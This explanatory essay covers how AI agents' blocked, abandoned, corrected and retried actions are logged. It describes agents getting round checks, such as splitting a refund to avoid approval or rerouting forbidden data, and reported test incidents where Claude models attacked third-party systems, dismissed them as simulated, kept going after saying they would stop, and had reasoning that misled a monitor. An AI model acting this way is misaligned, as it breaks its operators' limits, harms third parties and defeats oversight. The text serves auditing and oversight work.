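Suppose the shop's agent writes one command line that exports a customer list to a file, uploads the file to an outside website and then deletes the file. The policy check approves the line, but the network proxy blocks the upload after the list has been written to disk. If the agent wrote the line so that each part runs only when the one before it succeeds, the file stays on disk. Otherwise, the command goes on to delete the file, which removes some of the evidence.

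The export finished, the upload was blocked, and the deletion may or may not have happened, so neither "blocked" nor "failed" describes the whole command. The log needs one entry for the command with an outcome for each part, much as the EU's trading records have a code for partially filled orders. It should also show whether the block came before the command started or while it was running, because a command blocked before it started would have left no exported file to look for.

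The harness may receive only one result for the whole command line, in which case the log should record "unknown" for the parts it cannot distinguish. Summary labels are of limited help because they can miss part of the line. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's traces classify a shell command by its first program alone, so a line that begins with a version-control command gets that category even if it ends with an upload. An investigator therefore needs the full text.

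When someone approves an action with changes, the action that runs is no longer the one the agent proposed. For example, a manager might change the request for $450 to $400 and approve it. Claude Code allows this kind of edit and logs the decision as "accept", but the arguments in the decision entry may differ from those in the result. A reader who sees only the result would think the agent had proposed $400, while one who sees only the decision might think the customer received $450.

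The manager's change is best described as blocking one refund and authorising another. The log should record both versions, the name of the person who made the change, and whether the agent learned of it. An agent that didn't learn of it may tell the customer to expect $450, and the model would not have caused that error. The log should record changes in the same way when an automatic filter removes data from a call. OpenPort is stricter about actions that require a preview. Its gateway blocks automatic execution if the arguments no longer match the preview's hash. An optional extension also blocks an approved action if the data it would affect has changed since the preview.

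An approval can cover more than the call the user was shown. Claude Code uses the label "user_temporary" both for a one-time "Yes" and for permission to edit or read files for the rest of the session. In interactive sessions, later calls under that permission appear as "config". To trace those calls to a person, an investigator has to find the earlier approval and know what it covered.

### Why keep a record if nothing happened?

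It is reasonable to argue that most individual blocked actions need no audit, because the control worked and nobody lost money. Many blocks result from typing errors, outdated permissions or routine requests to an unfamiliar website. Recording them takes up storage, may capture private data and can add to the alerts that staff already overlook, as staff did at Citigroup.

But blocking an action also has consequences. The refusal delayed a $450 payment that the shop's customer was owed. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards. The same reasoning applies to refusals, which people can contest only if there is a record of them.

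A block also stops only one call. If planted text in an invitation caused the calendar assistant to request salary data, the text remains after the block, and the assistant still has its other tools. OpenAI uses Codex logs to investigate events like this. When its security software flags something unusual, an AI system examines the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the approval decisions and any network blocks. It then helps the security team distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. OpenAI doesn't report how often this sorting is correct, so it's unclear how useful the records of blocks are to investigators.

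Firms also need records of blocks to test their rules. A rule that has never blocked anything may be unnecessary, or it may contain a misspelled tool name. To tell which, a firm needs to know how many relevant calls the agent made as well as how many the rule stopped. For policies on trial, AWS counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed, and treats a sustained zero as a sign that enforcement won't block current traffic. A sustained zero doesn't show that the rule would catch the harmful calls it was written for. AWS also warns that some evaluations are incomplete, and counts those separately.

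Finally, firms need to know how often their controls stop legitimate work. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks Codex or asks for approval, and where the settings need adjusting. But a count doesn't show which blocks were mistakes. For filters that give each request a confidence score, AWS suggests sampling requests from the high, middle and low ranges and classifying each as benign or malicious. Reviewers can do this for blocked calls only if they can see what the agent proposed, which is the strongest practical reason to log each call's arguments. Observation mode provides the same evidence without disrupting anyone's work, but it lets bad calls through, including refunds like Kanno's $2,000.

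These requirements don't oblige anyone to read every entry. Zhu and colleagues let a gateway count requests with invalid credentials in bulk rather than log each one, because an attacker could otherwise flood the log. That exception makes sense when the gateway can't tell which agent is calling, but it would be a poor reason to discard the refused calls of an agent the firm deployed.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

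Agents usually finish a task with a message about what they did, but a firm can't rely on it to mention every blocked action. The model writes the message and may leave a blocked action out, for example because the harness has since replaced that part of the transcript with a summary.

An omission doesn't necessarily show that the model was trying to conceal something. How much an agent reports may also depend on the product's instructions to the model, and a record of refusals shouldn't depend on those instructions. Zhu and colleagues do not assume that the model is trustworthy, and they require the gateway itself to log refusals.

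Even a completely honest agent can report only the information it receives. A blocked connection may look like an ordinary network fault, and a manager may have changed the amount without the agent knowing. In observation mode, the agent receives a normal result and has no reason to suspect that a rule would have blocked the call.

The agent's message is still worth keeping alongside the log. If the log shows that the check refused a $450 refund and the message mentions only two successful refunds of $225, the shop can compare them and see that the agent didn't report the refusal.

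## Actions the agent abandoned or corrected itself

An agent that changes its mind before making a call, as the shop's agent did with its $4,500 refund, does not trigger the refusal that the policy check can log when an action is blocked.

### How far the action got

An agent can drop an action at four points, and each leaves different evidence. The examples in the table are variations on the invented refund.

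| How far the action got | Example | Evidence | Where it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea in the reasoning trace | The agent considers offering store credit and decides against it | A sentence in the trace | The provider withholds or shortens the trace |
| A full draft of a call, never sent | The agent writes out a $4,500 refund for order 118, then corrects the amount | The draft, in the trace | The provider's summary leaves out the wrong figure |
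| A multi-step action, stopped midway | The agent sends one refund of $225 and decides not to send the other | Entries for the steps that ran | Nobody logs the decision to stop |
| A completed action, undone | The agent refunds $4,500, cancels that and refunds $450 | Entries for all three calls | A database keeps only the latest amount |

Unless a log records a reply's status, an unsent draft that was cut off can look like one the model abandoned. According to OpenAI's documentation, a reply that reaches its length limit comes back with the status "incomplete", sometimes before the model has produced any visible text. Anthropic's *Thinking* page describes a fixed sentence that can stand in for unfinished work on some Claude models: "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished." By default, though, the block that would contain this sentence comes back empty.

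Multi-step actions have the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude Mythos 5's attack ended because the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used up the text it was allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when the system it was attacking no longer responded. Only an internal research model stopped because it had concluded that the target was out of bounds. A bare list of tool calls would show that each attack stopped, but not why.

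The harness can prevent this confusion by writing a closing entry that gives the cause of the stop, such as a decision by the agent or a person, a time limit, or a fault. The entry should also list the steps that had already run, because stopping does not reverse them. Before the research model stopped, it had downloaded files and placed a remote-control script on someone else's machine.

Undoing a completed action is a separate action that may fail or only partly work. A payment company may be able to cancel a refund before the money moves, but nobody can recall an e-mail that the customer has read. The log therefore needs separate entries for the original call and the reversal, an identifier that links them, and a note of any effects the reversal did not undo.

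### When a thought becomes a proposal

A firm could try to record every action its model mentions, only definite calls with arguments, or only what leaves the model.

Recording every mention might give an early warning, but in the case of Mythos 5, a log of definite calls would have given one almost as early. The model planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic reports that at action 82 it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, and then decided that the internet it could reach was probably simulated. It published the package more than 1,300 actions later. By action 300, it had already tried many e-mail providers in order to register an account, and a log of definite calls would have recorded those attempts.

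Models consider some actions in order to reject them. Anthropic describes thinking as a stage in which Claude tries approaches, checks results and abandons paths that don't hold up. If each abandoned path counted as a near miss, an agent that considered more dangers would have a worse record. Even the thought "I must not send this to a different card" would count, because it mentions sending money to a different card. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a mention, probably using a second model, whose mistakes would become part of the record.

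Requiring a definite call, one that leaves nothing to decide, removes most of this noise. "Refund the customer" doesn't qualify because it gives no amount, but the $4,500 draft does because it names the tool, the order and the amount. Saved files are harder to classify. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes old customer records, saves it and never runs it. Saving the file was a completed call with the script as an argument, so a log that keeps arguments already contains the script. It would be unwise to call the deletion abandoned, though, because anyone could still run the file.

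Recording whatever leaves the model is the easiest rule for software to apply, because the harness receives all of it. But the rule would also cover a chat message promising the customer $4,500, which is not a tool call, although the customer may rely on it. The rule also depends on the provider's settings, because the $4,500 draft in the model's reasoning would need a record only if the provider returns that reasoning.

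The most workable rule combines the last two. The log records every definite call that reaches the harness, whether the harness runs, refuses or discards it. Other text, including promises to customers and any reasoning the provider returns, stays in the transcript. The $4,500 draft is still an abandoned action, but it gets no entry of its own, because a shop can't promise to log text it may never receive. Unsent text can also contain private details nobody meant to store.

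This rule has a drawback, because if the agent split the $450 refund to avoid asking for approval, the evidence is most likely to be in the reasoning trace.

### The limits of reasoning traces

Most firms that deploy agents never receive the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic says no setting returns it. By default, the newest Claude models return an empty field and a signature that contains an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports searching Claude Code's session logs for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

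A firm can ask for a summary of the agent's reasoning, which a different model writes. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may leave out a wrong figure that the agent corrected a line later. Anthropic returns some passages only in encrypted form for safety reasons. A firm could tell the model to write its reasoning into its answer, but Anthropic warns that several models might refuse. A firm could also keep the encrypted signatures in case they become useful. Anthropic's servers can decrypt them, but the documentation describes this as a way to continue a conversation, not as a service for investigators.

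OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either, and it returns a summary only if the firm asks for one. The reply does give the number of reasoning tokens, the small units of text that models process. From that number, the shop could learn that its agent reasoned at length before splitting the refund, but not what it considered.

Software can also remove an agent's reasoning partway through a task. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a piece of reasoning if the harness later edits the part of the conversation that came before it, for example by rewriting a tool result. The agent might then abandon a plan because it no longer has the reasoning behind it. OpenAI reports these removals in a separate field, which is worth logging because the change of plan would otherwise look like the agent's own decision.

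Firms that run an open-weight model on their own machines can see everything it writes, but they can still lose its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, tells developers to drop the reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer and begun a new turn, although tool calls can remain. A firm that saves only the current conversation will therefore keep the calls but lose the reasons for them.

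Progress updates are a partial substitute. Before a tool call, some Claude models write a short note about what they have just found and what they will do next, and firms can choose to receive a summary of it. If the model writes that it will refund $450 and its next call is for $225, the log shows a change of plan. But the model can skip these notes, and Anthropic finds that it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls.

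Even a complete trace would not establish what the agent was doing, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices. In one test, Anthropic interrupted the research model's transcript and asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said it would not in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its plan. Some of the narrower plans may have been reasonable. Still, an agent's statement that it won't do something is weak evidence that it has abandoned the action, so an investigator needs to check the calls that followed.

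Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos 5's internal activity into text to look for doubt the model had not stated. The model's written reasoning mentioned a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real, while the written reasoning expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

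A model's reasoning trace can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real had apparently persuaded the monitor. In the research model's incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which flagged the incident because the model had written about the harm it caused, but did not flag it from the tool calls alone. These results are a good reason to record both reasoning and actions, and to review the actions separately from the reasoning.

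### What hospitals learn from withdrawn orders

Self-corrections are more informative in large numbers, and hospitals have used them this way for over a decade. Clinicians sometimes order a drug or test in the electronic record of the wrong patient, notice the mistake, cancel the order and enter it again for the right one. The Wrong-Patient Retract-and-Reorder measure counts each time the hospital's logs show a clinician placing an order for one patient, cancelling it within 10 minutes, and placing it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

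*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these sequences were mistakes and confirmed 170 of 223 (76.2%). The study then applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient, roughly 1,300 per hospital. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at the average hospital. Staff had little reason to report orders they had already corrected, but the software had logged each step.

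Retract-and-reorder events were frequent enough for the researchers to test ways to prevent them. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. One group had to click to confirm the patient's details in an alert, another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering, and the third had no extra check. Compared with no check, the alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% and the typing requirement reduced them by 40%.

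A US government safety guide used to recommend that clinicians have only one patient's record open at a time, but a later trial found no detectable benefit from this limit. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly limited some of 3,356 clinicians to one record and let the others open up to four. The rates of wrong-patient sessions were almost the same, at 90.7 per 100,000 with the limit and 88.0 without it. This does not prove that extra open records are harmless, because clinicians who could open four still completed about two-thirds of their sessions with only one open. Other studies also found no benefit from the limit. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that the guide has now dropped the recommendation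 and strengthened its advice to display patients' photographs. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, linked photographs to 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system, though they did not assign the photographs at random.

The logs record what clinicians changed but not why. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers telephone the clinician within six hours to find out. In earlier focus groups and surveys, wrong-patient orders were blamed on clicking a neighbouring name in a list, but in the telephone interviews only 10.6% were attributed to that and 80.6% to interruptions.

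Spector and colleagues extend the method to other mistakes, such as the wrong drug or dose. In one year, clinicians in a large health system placed about 21.4 million orders and withdrew 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. Only 11,537 of the withdrawn orders matched the wrong-patient pattern. Clinicians reordered another 112,114 for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. The remaining two-thirds included cancellations that weren't errors. A clinician might cancel an order because a test result has just arrived, so a withdrawal alone is weak evidence of a mistake.

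An operator could search its agents' logs in the same way. For the shop, an event might be a refund that the agent issues, cancels within a few minutes and replaces with a different amount for the same order. To make this search possible, the log must record the time, target and arguments of all three calls, and whether the agent or a manager cancelled the first refund. The shop could then run its own trials. For example, it could give half of its sessions a refund tool that displays the order total and see whether the agent corrects itself less often.

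The hospitals' time limits would need to be tested again for agents, because an agent can make and correct a mistake in seconds. The events would also have to be confirmed differently, because a model's account of its own actions is unreliable. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, 13% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, compared with 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. The shop should check the refund against the order instead. If the goods cost $450, a $4,500 refund was a mistake.

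Some of the hospitals' exclusions would be wrong for a shop. The wrong-dose measure excludes a cancelled 40 mg order if the clinician replaces it with two 20 mg orders, because the total dose is the same. If a shop copied this rule, it would exclude a cancelled $450 refund that an agent replaced with two $225 refunds, but an auditor would want to see that change.

The measure also counts only the mistakes that someone catches. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that it misses errors that reach the patient, but they defend it by arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are far more common. For an agent, a falling count could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or notices fewer of them, so the shop would also have to track complaints and refunds that staff later correct.

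### An attack that stopped once

The research model's decision to stop its attack was a single event that investigators could not compare with a large set of similar ones. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. When the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, the model searched for it and reached the public internet. It ran tests, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and attacked neighbouring machines belonging to uninvolved third parties, gaining access to one. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

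After the first disclosure, on 30 July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that the model had realised where it was and "ceased its attack". That account is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model stops whenever it learns its target is real.

Anthropic later tested how reliably the model would stop by restarting it many times from the same point in the transcript and letting it take up to ten more actions. In some reruns, the researchers changed the evidence in the transcript, and in others they wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning.

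| What the researchers changed | Share of reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| The company's details, to make it look fictitious | 0% |
| Opening words stating that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Neutral opening words | 14% |
| Opening words stating that the situation was real | 100% |

The model never stopped without evidence that the company was real, and it usually continued even when it had that evidence. It stopped reliably only when the researchers had already written the conclusion into its reasoning.

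A model that rarely stops within ten actions may still stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within n stretches would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ, or about 43% after 100 actions and 94% after 500. But if the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are closer to independent or strongly correlated.

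The reruns are imperfect evidence too. They began with a transcript already full of hacking, which may have made the model more likely to continue. In Anthropic's reruns of this kind that last several turns, another model makes up the results of the tool calls, and a language model judges what happened. So 5.5% is the rate at one moment in one transcript, not the rate at which this model stops in general. It is still much better evidence than the original stop, which would look the same in the log whether the model stops at such a moment nearly always or one time in eighteen. To run this kind of test, investigators need the full transcript up to the decision, because they can't restart the agent from an entry that reads "agent stopped: target out of scope".

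Whether an agent abandons a task also depends on whether it has a way to do so. In another set of reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could use a command to end the task, without penalty, if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. The model used the command within four turns in every rerun that started when it discovered that its practice machine was gone. It did so within ten turns in 40% of the reruns that started while it was debating whether the internet was real.

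The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session, but between attempts it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. Its attempts to stop are a large part of why Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three. A log that recorded only the actions that took effect would include the break-in but omit all eight attempts to stop.

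## Repeated attempts and how to link them

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its task. Counting the eight commands together makes sense only because they had the same aim, which a log of unconnected entries might not show. To interpret a retry, an investigator needs to know which earlier attempt it follows, why the agent tried again and what it changed.

### Three reasons for trying again

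An agent may resend a request because it got no answer, as the shop's agent did with its second refund of $225. It may also repeat an action that ended in an error, which makes sense if the payment company was too busy but not if the order number was wrong. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about agent software, describes 33 retry loops, in which an agent repeated the same or an equivalent action until it reached a limit or the user stepped in. In one loop, the agent tried to replace text that a file did not contain, reread the file, and then tried an edit with the same problem.

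An agent may instead change an action after a block, as when the shop's agent split the $450 refund. The new version may get around the rule. Changing an action after an error, such as correcting an order number, is usually harmless.

An action may have taken effect even when the service returns an error. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and e-mail. In some runs, the service carried out a request but reported a server error. The six strongest models then duplicated the action in 8% of runs, and two weaker ones did so in 47%. For an error like this, the log should record the exact response and mark the action's effect as unknown.

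### Resending without acting twice

When a refund request times out, it may never have run, it may have run but the reply was lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent can look up the customer's refunds, but that won't reveal a request that is still on its way.

Li proves that such checks can't solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always completes its task within time T when the original request never runs, which requires resending the request by T. If the original is only slow and runs after T, the agent has the same information until T as if the original had never run. It therefore resends the request, and the action happens twice.

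In Li's tests, the strongest models usually checked before resending. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs where the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs where the request was still on its way. Waiting longer helped only partly, as a harness that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

An idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request, avoids the problem because the receiver acts at most once on each key. If an agent resends with the same key until it gets an answer, the action happens exactly once. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among resends of slow requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate, while 68% of the 56 whose first request had no key did. In two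 more cases the agent made up a new key for the resend, and both caused duplicates.

How the software generates the key matters too. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the call's arguments, and the timestamp bucket is a block of time. Under this formula, the shop's two $225 refunds would get the same key if they fell within one block, because they have the same agent, action and arguments. The payment company would treat the second as a repeat, and the customer would receive only $225. If the agent sent a refund again just after a new block began, the second request would get a new key, and the customer might receive that refund twice.

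In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool's specification lists the input fields that determine the key. A field such as "part 2 of 2" would separate the shop's two refunds, but only if someone had included it. It seems safer for the harness to create a new key for each intended action, store it before sending the request, and reuse it only to resend that request. Zhu and colleagues require something similar in OpenPort, where an application's identifier and a key must together identify one outcome.

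The harness still needs a signal that a call is a resend, since the model's second request for $225 looks the same as a request for another $225. The model could identify the call it wants to resend and leave the key to the harness, because models can mishandle keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models by showing them both a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions and the invalid one in 11. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

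A retry with the wrong key can still turn out well, because the original request may have failed. Liu and colleagues therefore judge the decision to retry separately from its result. They count a retry as justified only if it uses the original key while that key is still valid, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. A log therefore needs to include the key and the result of any check the agent made before resending, because a record of a single refund doesn't establish that the agent acted safely.

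When a service doesn't accept keys, Mansoor and colleagues resend an action only after confirming that it hasn't succeeded. They describe the remaining risk as a small window, but Li's 56% figure suggests that the window isn't small when requests are slow.

### The fields that link attempts

Here is how the shop's log might link the refund calls. Call 3 is the blocked request for $450, and all four entries would also carry the same goal identifier, "refund order 118".

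| Call | Action | Attempt | Follows | Change | Idempotency key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refund $450 | 1 | None | None | None sent | Blocked |
| 4 | Refund $225 | 2 | Call 3 | Half the amount, part 1 of 2 | A | Confirmed |
| 5 | Refund $225 | 2 | Call 3 | Half the amount, part 2 of 2 | B | No answer |
| 6 | Refund $225 | 3 | Call 5 | None | B | Confirmed |

The attempt number counts tries at the goal, so both halves of the split refund belong to attempt 2. The link to an earlier call shows that call 6 repeats call 5, not call 4. Calls 5 and 6 share a key, so the customer should have received $450, not $675, provided the payment company honours keys and still had this one on file. In the contract that Liu and colleagues simulated, the service keeps keys for 24 hours.

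The idempotency key can't link the split refund to the blocked one, because a changed action needs a new key. Li's simulated billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a key reused with different arguments. The log has to connect the two refunds through the link to the earlier call instead. The harness should work out what changed by comparing the arguments, because the model's own description of the change may be wrong.

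The goal identifier is the hardest field to fill in. A harness can easily give every call the identifier of the user's request, but one request may involve several goals. An agent may also pursue the same goal with another tool, for example by issuing $450 of store credit after the check blocks a refund. Software could group calls that mention the same order, and a reviewer could then decide whether they share a goal. Some of those groupings will be wrong, so the log should mark them as inferred.

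### Complying with a rule or getting round it

A firm may want an agent to modify a blocked action and try again. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an e-mail, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the approved e-mail, an auditor can't tell whether the agent evaded the policy. It would also help to know whether the approver saw the blocked version.

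To judge a modified retry, a reviewer needs the rule and its purpose, the refusal message, and both versions of the action. The reviewer also needs the agent's other actions towards the same goal, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a shop forbids sending customers' phone numbers to outside companies. Its agent tries to e-mail a courier a delivery list that includes phone numbers, and a check blocks the e-mail. The agent might then delete the numbers and send the rest of the list. Or it might upload the full list to a file-sharing site, then delete the numbers from the e-mail and add a link to the file.

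Both new e-mails pass the check because neither contains phone numbers. Comparing each with the blocked version shows that the agent removed the forbidden data. The reviewer needs the record of the upload, linked to the same goal, to see that the courier still got the numbers in the second case.

A reviewer mainly has to decide whether the allowed actions together produced the result the rule was meant to prevent, and can often do so without knowing the agent's reasons. For the split refund, the answer depends only on whether the shop's limit applies to the whole refund or to each payment.

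The agent's reasons matter more when the shop chooses a remedy. The shop should write a clearer refusal message if the agent misunderstood, but it may need to reduce the agent's permissions if the agent looks for ways around refusals. In either case, if the limit applies to the total refund for an order, the check should add up all of that order's refunds.

### The arithmetic of repetition

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still fail against a persistent agent. If it wrongly passes a forbidden action with probability p each time, independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

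P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance is about 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 64% after 50.

A short test can easily miss a 2% error rate. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a policy check that some of them helped develop, blocked all 48 attacks in a test. A check that misses 2% of attacks would also block all 48 about 38% of the time (0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38).

Suppose 1,000 agents each try a forbidden action until it gets through or they have made 50 attempts. The table gives the expected contents of a full log and of one that keeps only each agent's last attempt.

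| | Full log | Last attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | About 31,800 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | About 31,150 | 364 |
| Allowed | 636 | 636 |
| Share allowed | 2% | 64% |

The shorter log overstates the check's error rate by a factor of 32 and leaves out nearly 99% of the blocks. The check recorded those 636 actions as allowed, so a reader may not notice the errors.

Logging only the last attempt distorts error rates in the opposite direction. Suppose a payment company's system fails 20% of the time, independently, and the harness tries each refund up to four times. For 1,000 refunds, a full log would contain about 1,250 attempts and 250 failures. A log of only each refund's last attempt would contain about two failures, so the system would seem to fail 0.16% of the time.

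In both examples, keeping the number of attempts would be enough to correct the rate, because every attempt before the last must have been blocked or failed. But the number doesn't show whether the agent changed anything between attempts.

The 64% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. A fixed rule returns the same result each time it receives the same call. If it wrongly passes 2% of forbidden actions, the chance that a forbidden call gets through is still 2% after 50 attempts. If a check instead never misses half of the forbidden actions and misses the other half 4% of the time, the average error rate is still 2%, but the chance over 50 attempts is about 44%. The formula overestimates the chance when the error rate varies between actions but stays constant for each one.

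If agents learn from refusals, a calculation that uses the first attempt's chance of success for every attempt gives too low a figure. An agent with a 2% chance of getting through on its first attempt and a 5% chance on each later one has a 92% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts.

Experiments with faulty tools suggest that repeated attempts are often far from independent. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second result completed about 60% of tasks when the fault affected one call, but only 27% when the fault persisted. Li ran 868 scenarios twice, and the two runs agreed 96% of the time on whether the agent duplicated an action, so the outcome depended much more on the situation than on chance.

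A firm can look for such patterns in its own log by calculating the share of first attempts that get through, then the share of second attempts, and so on. A constant share is consistent with independent attempts, while a rising share suggests that agents are learning how to get past the check. The firm needs attempt numbers to calculate these shares, and the arguments of each attempt to find out what the agents learned.

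### Missing and merged retries

Temporal, a general-purpose system that runs multi-step jobs and automatically retries failed steps, merges those retries in its history on purpose. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, while a step is being retried, the history records only that the step was scheduled. The entry that it started appears together with the final outcome. An answer on Temporal's forum, *When does Temporal write the ActivityTaskStarted event into workflow history?*, explains that this keeps retries from filling up the history, which has a limit of 50,000 events.

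The history records the number of attempts, as another forum answer explains in *Activity started without corresponding event in execution history*. It also records the failure that caused the last retry, according to *Activity Not Being Called On Retry*. A firm could calculate a failure rate from this history, but it couldn't tell whether an earlier attempt had failed for a different reason. Temporal's guidance, *Retry Alerting via Metrics*, warns that when a step retries indefinitely, its failures are "invisible at the system level until something breaks". It recommends counting attempts automatically and alerting staff once they pass a threshold.

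Software between the model and the service can also retry requests. Li tested a common setup in which this software resends failed requests up to three times, so the transcript shows one call where the service may have received four. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% with this setup. The agent's final report is unlikely to reveal the problem. In Li's main experiment, which had no automatic resending, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. The software that sends the requests therefore has to log each attempt.

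It's unclear how often agent logs omit retries altogether. Nian and colleagues write that retries are often missing or poorly represented, citing *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). But *AgentRx* examines where failed runs went wrong, using 170 detailed traces, and doesn't measure how many retries ordinary logs leave out. Nian and colleagues also compared published tools and frameworks and found that few cover retries and approvals as distinct phases. That is a reason to expect gaps, but the comparison didn't measure how often logs from systems in use omit retries.

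AgentRx is better evidence of what a log would lose by merging repeated attempts. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and 68% of the runs had at least two. One run had 22, including nine failures to find information for a particular date. The first failure isn't always the decisive one. In another run, the system recovered from two failures to obtain a document, then failed for good when an agent tried to open a file that didn't exist. A log that merged these attempts could make the trouble obtaining the document look like the cause.

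Reviewers may overlook retries even when the log contains all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, gave five language models condensed traces of agent runs and asked for up to three likely faults from a list of eleven conditions, including "no fault". In 25 traces, an agent had made the same call at least three times, and the trace showed the number of repeats. The models named the loop in 2 to 12 of those 25 traces. Random guessing would have named it in about seven.

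A simple program that flags any call made three or more times would have caught all 25. It would also have flagged a run in which the software checked a queue for new events 1,591 times, although those checks were not the fault the researchers had introduced. Zhang and colleagues condensed those checks into one row and kept the count.

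## Whether every attempt left a record

Failure rates and attempt numbers are accurate only if the log has no missing entries, and a missing entry is hard to notice because the entries around it look normal. Entries can go missing without tampering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 395 records that programming agents' harnesses wrote about their own runs. It finds 33 that would mislead a reader, most of them because the SWE-agent harness had left out tool calls.

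### Completeness, coverage and integrity

A log has integrity if nobody can alter or remove an existing entry unnoticed. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that pass through the point where the software writes log entries.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. A firm's agent e-mails documents to outsiders and keeps a signed log. The signatures are valid and the log lists three e-mails, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, which would be a failure of coverage. The log may have dropped the entry, which would make the log incomplete. Or a person may have used the same account, in which case nothing is missing. The signatures can't show which of these happened,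 because they verify only the entries in the log.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an auditor who sees only the agent's own log can never confirm that every e-mail had approval. Suppose the agent sends two approved e-mails and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor must reach the same conclusion, but "every e-mail had approval" is true only in the first. Signing the log doesn't help, since the same signed log fits both cases. Disproving the claim takes only one e-mail and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

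To confirm that every attempt left a record, an auditor needs a log that neither the agent nor its operators write, such as the mail gateway's. Zhao and colleagues cite a test from *Hearsay* in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

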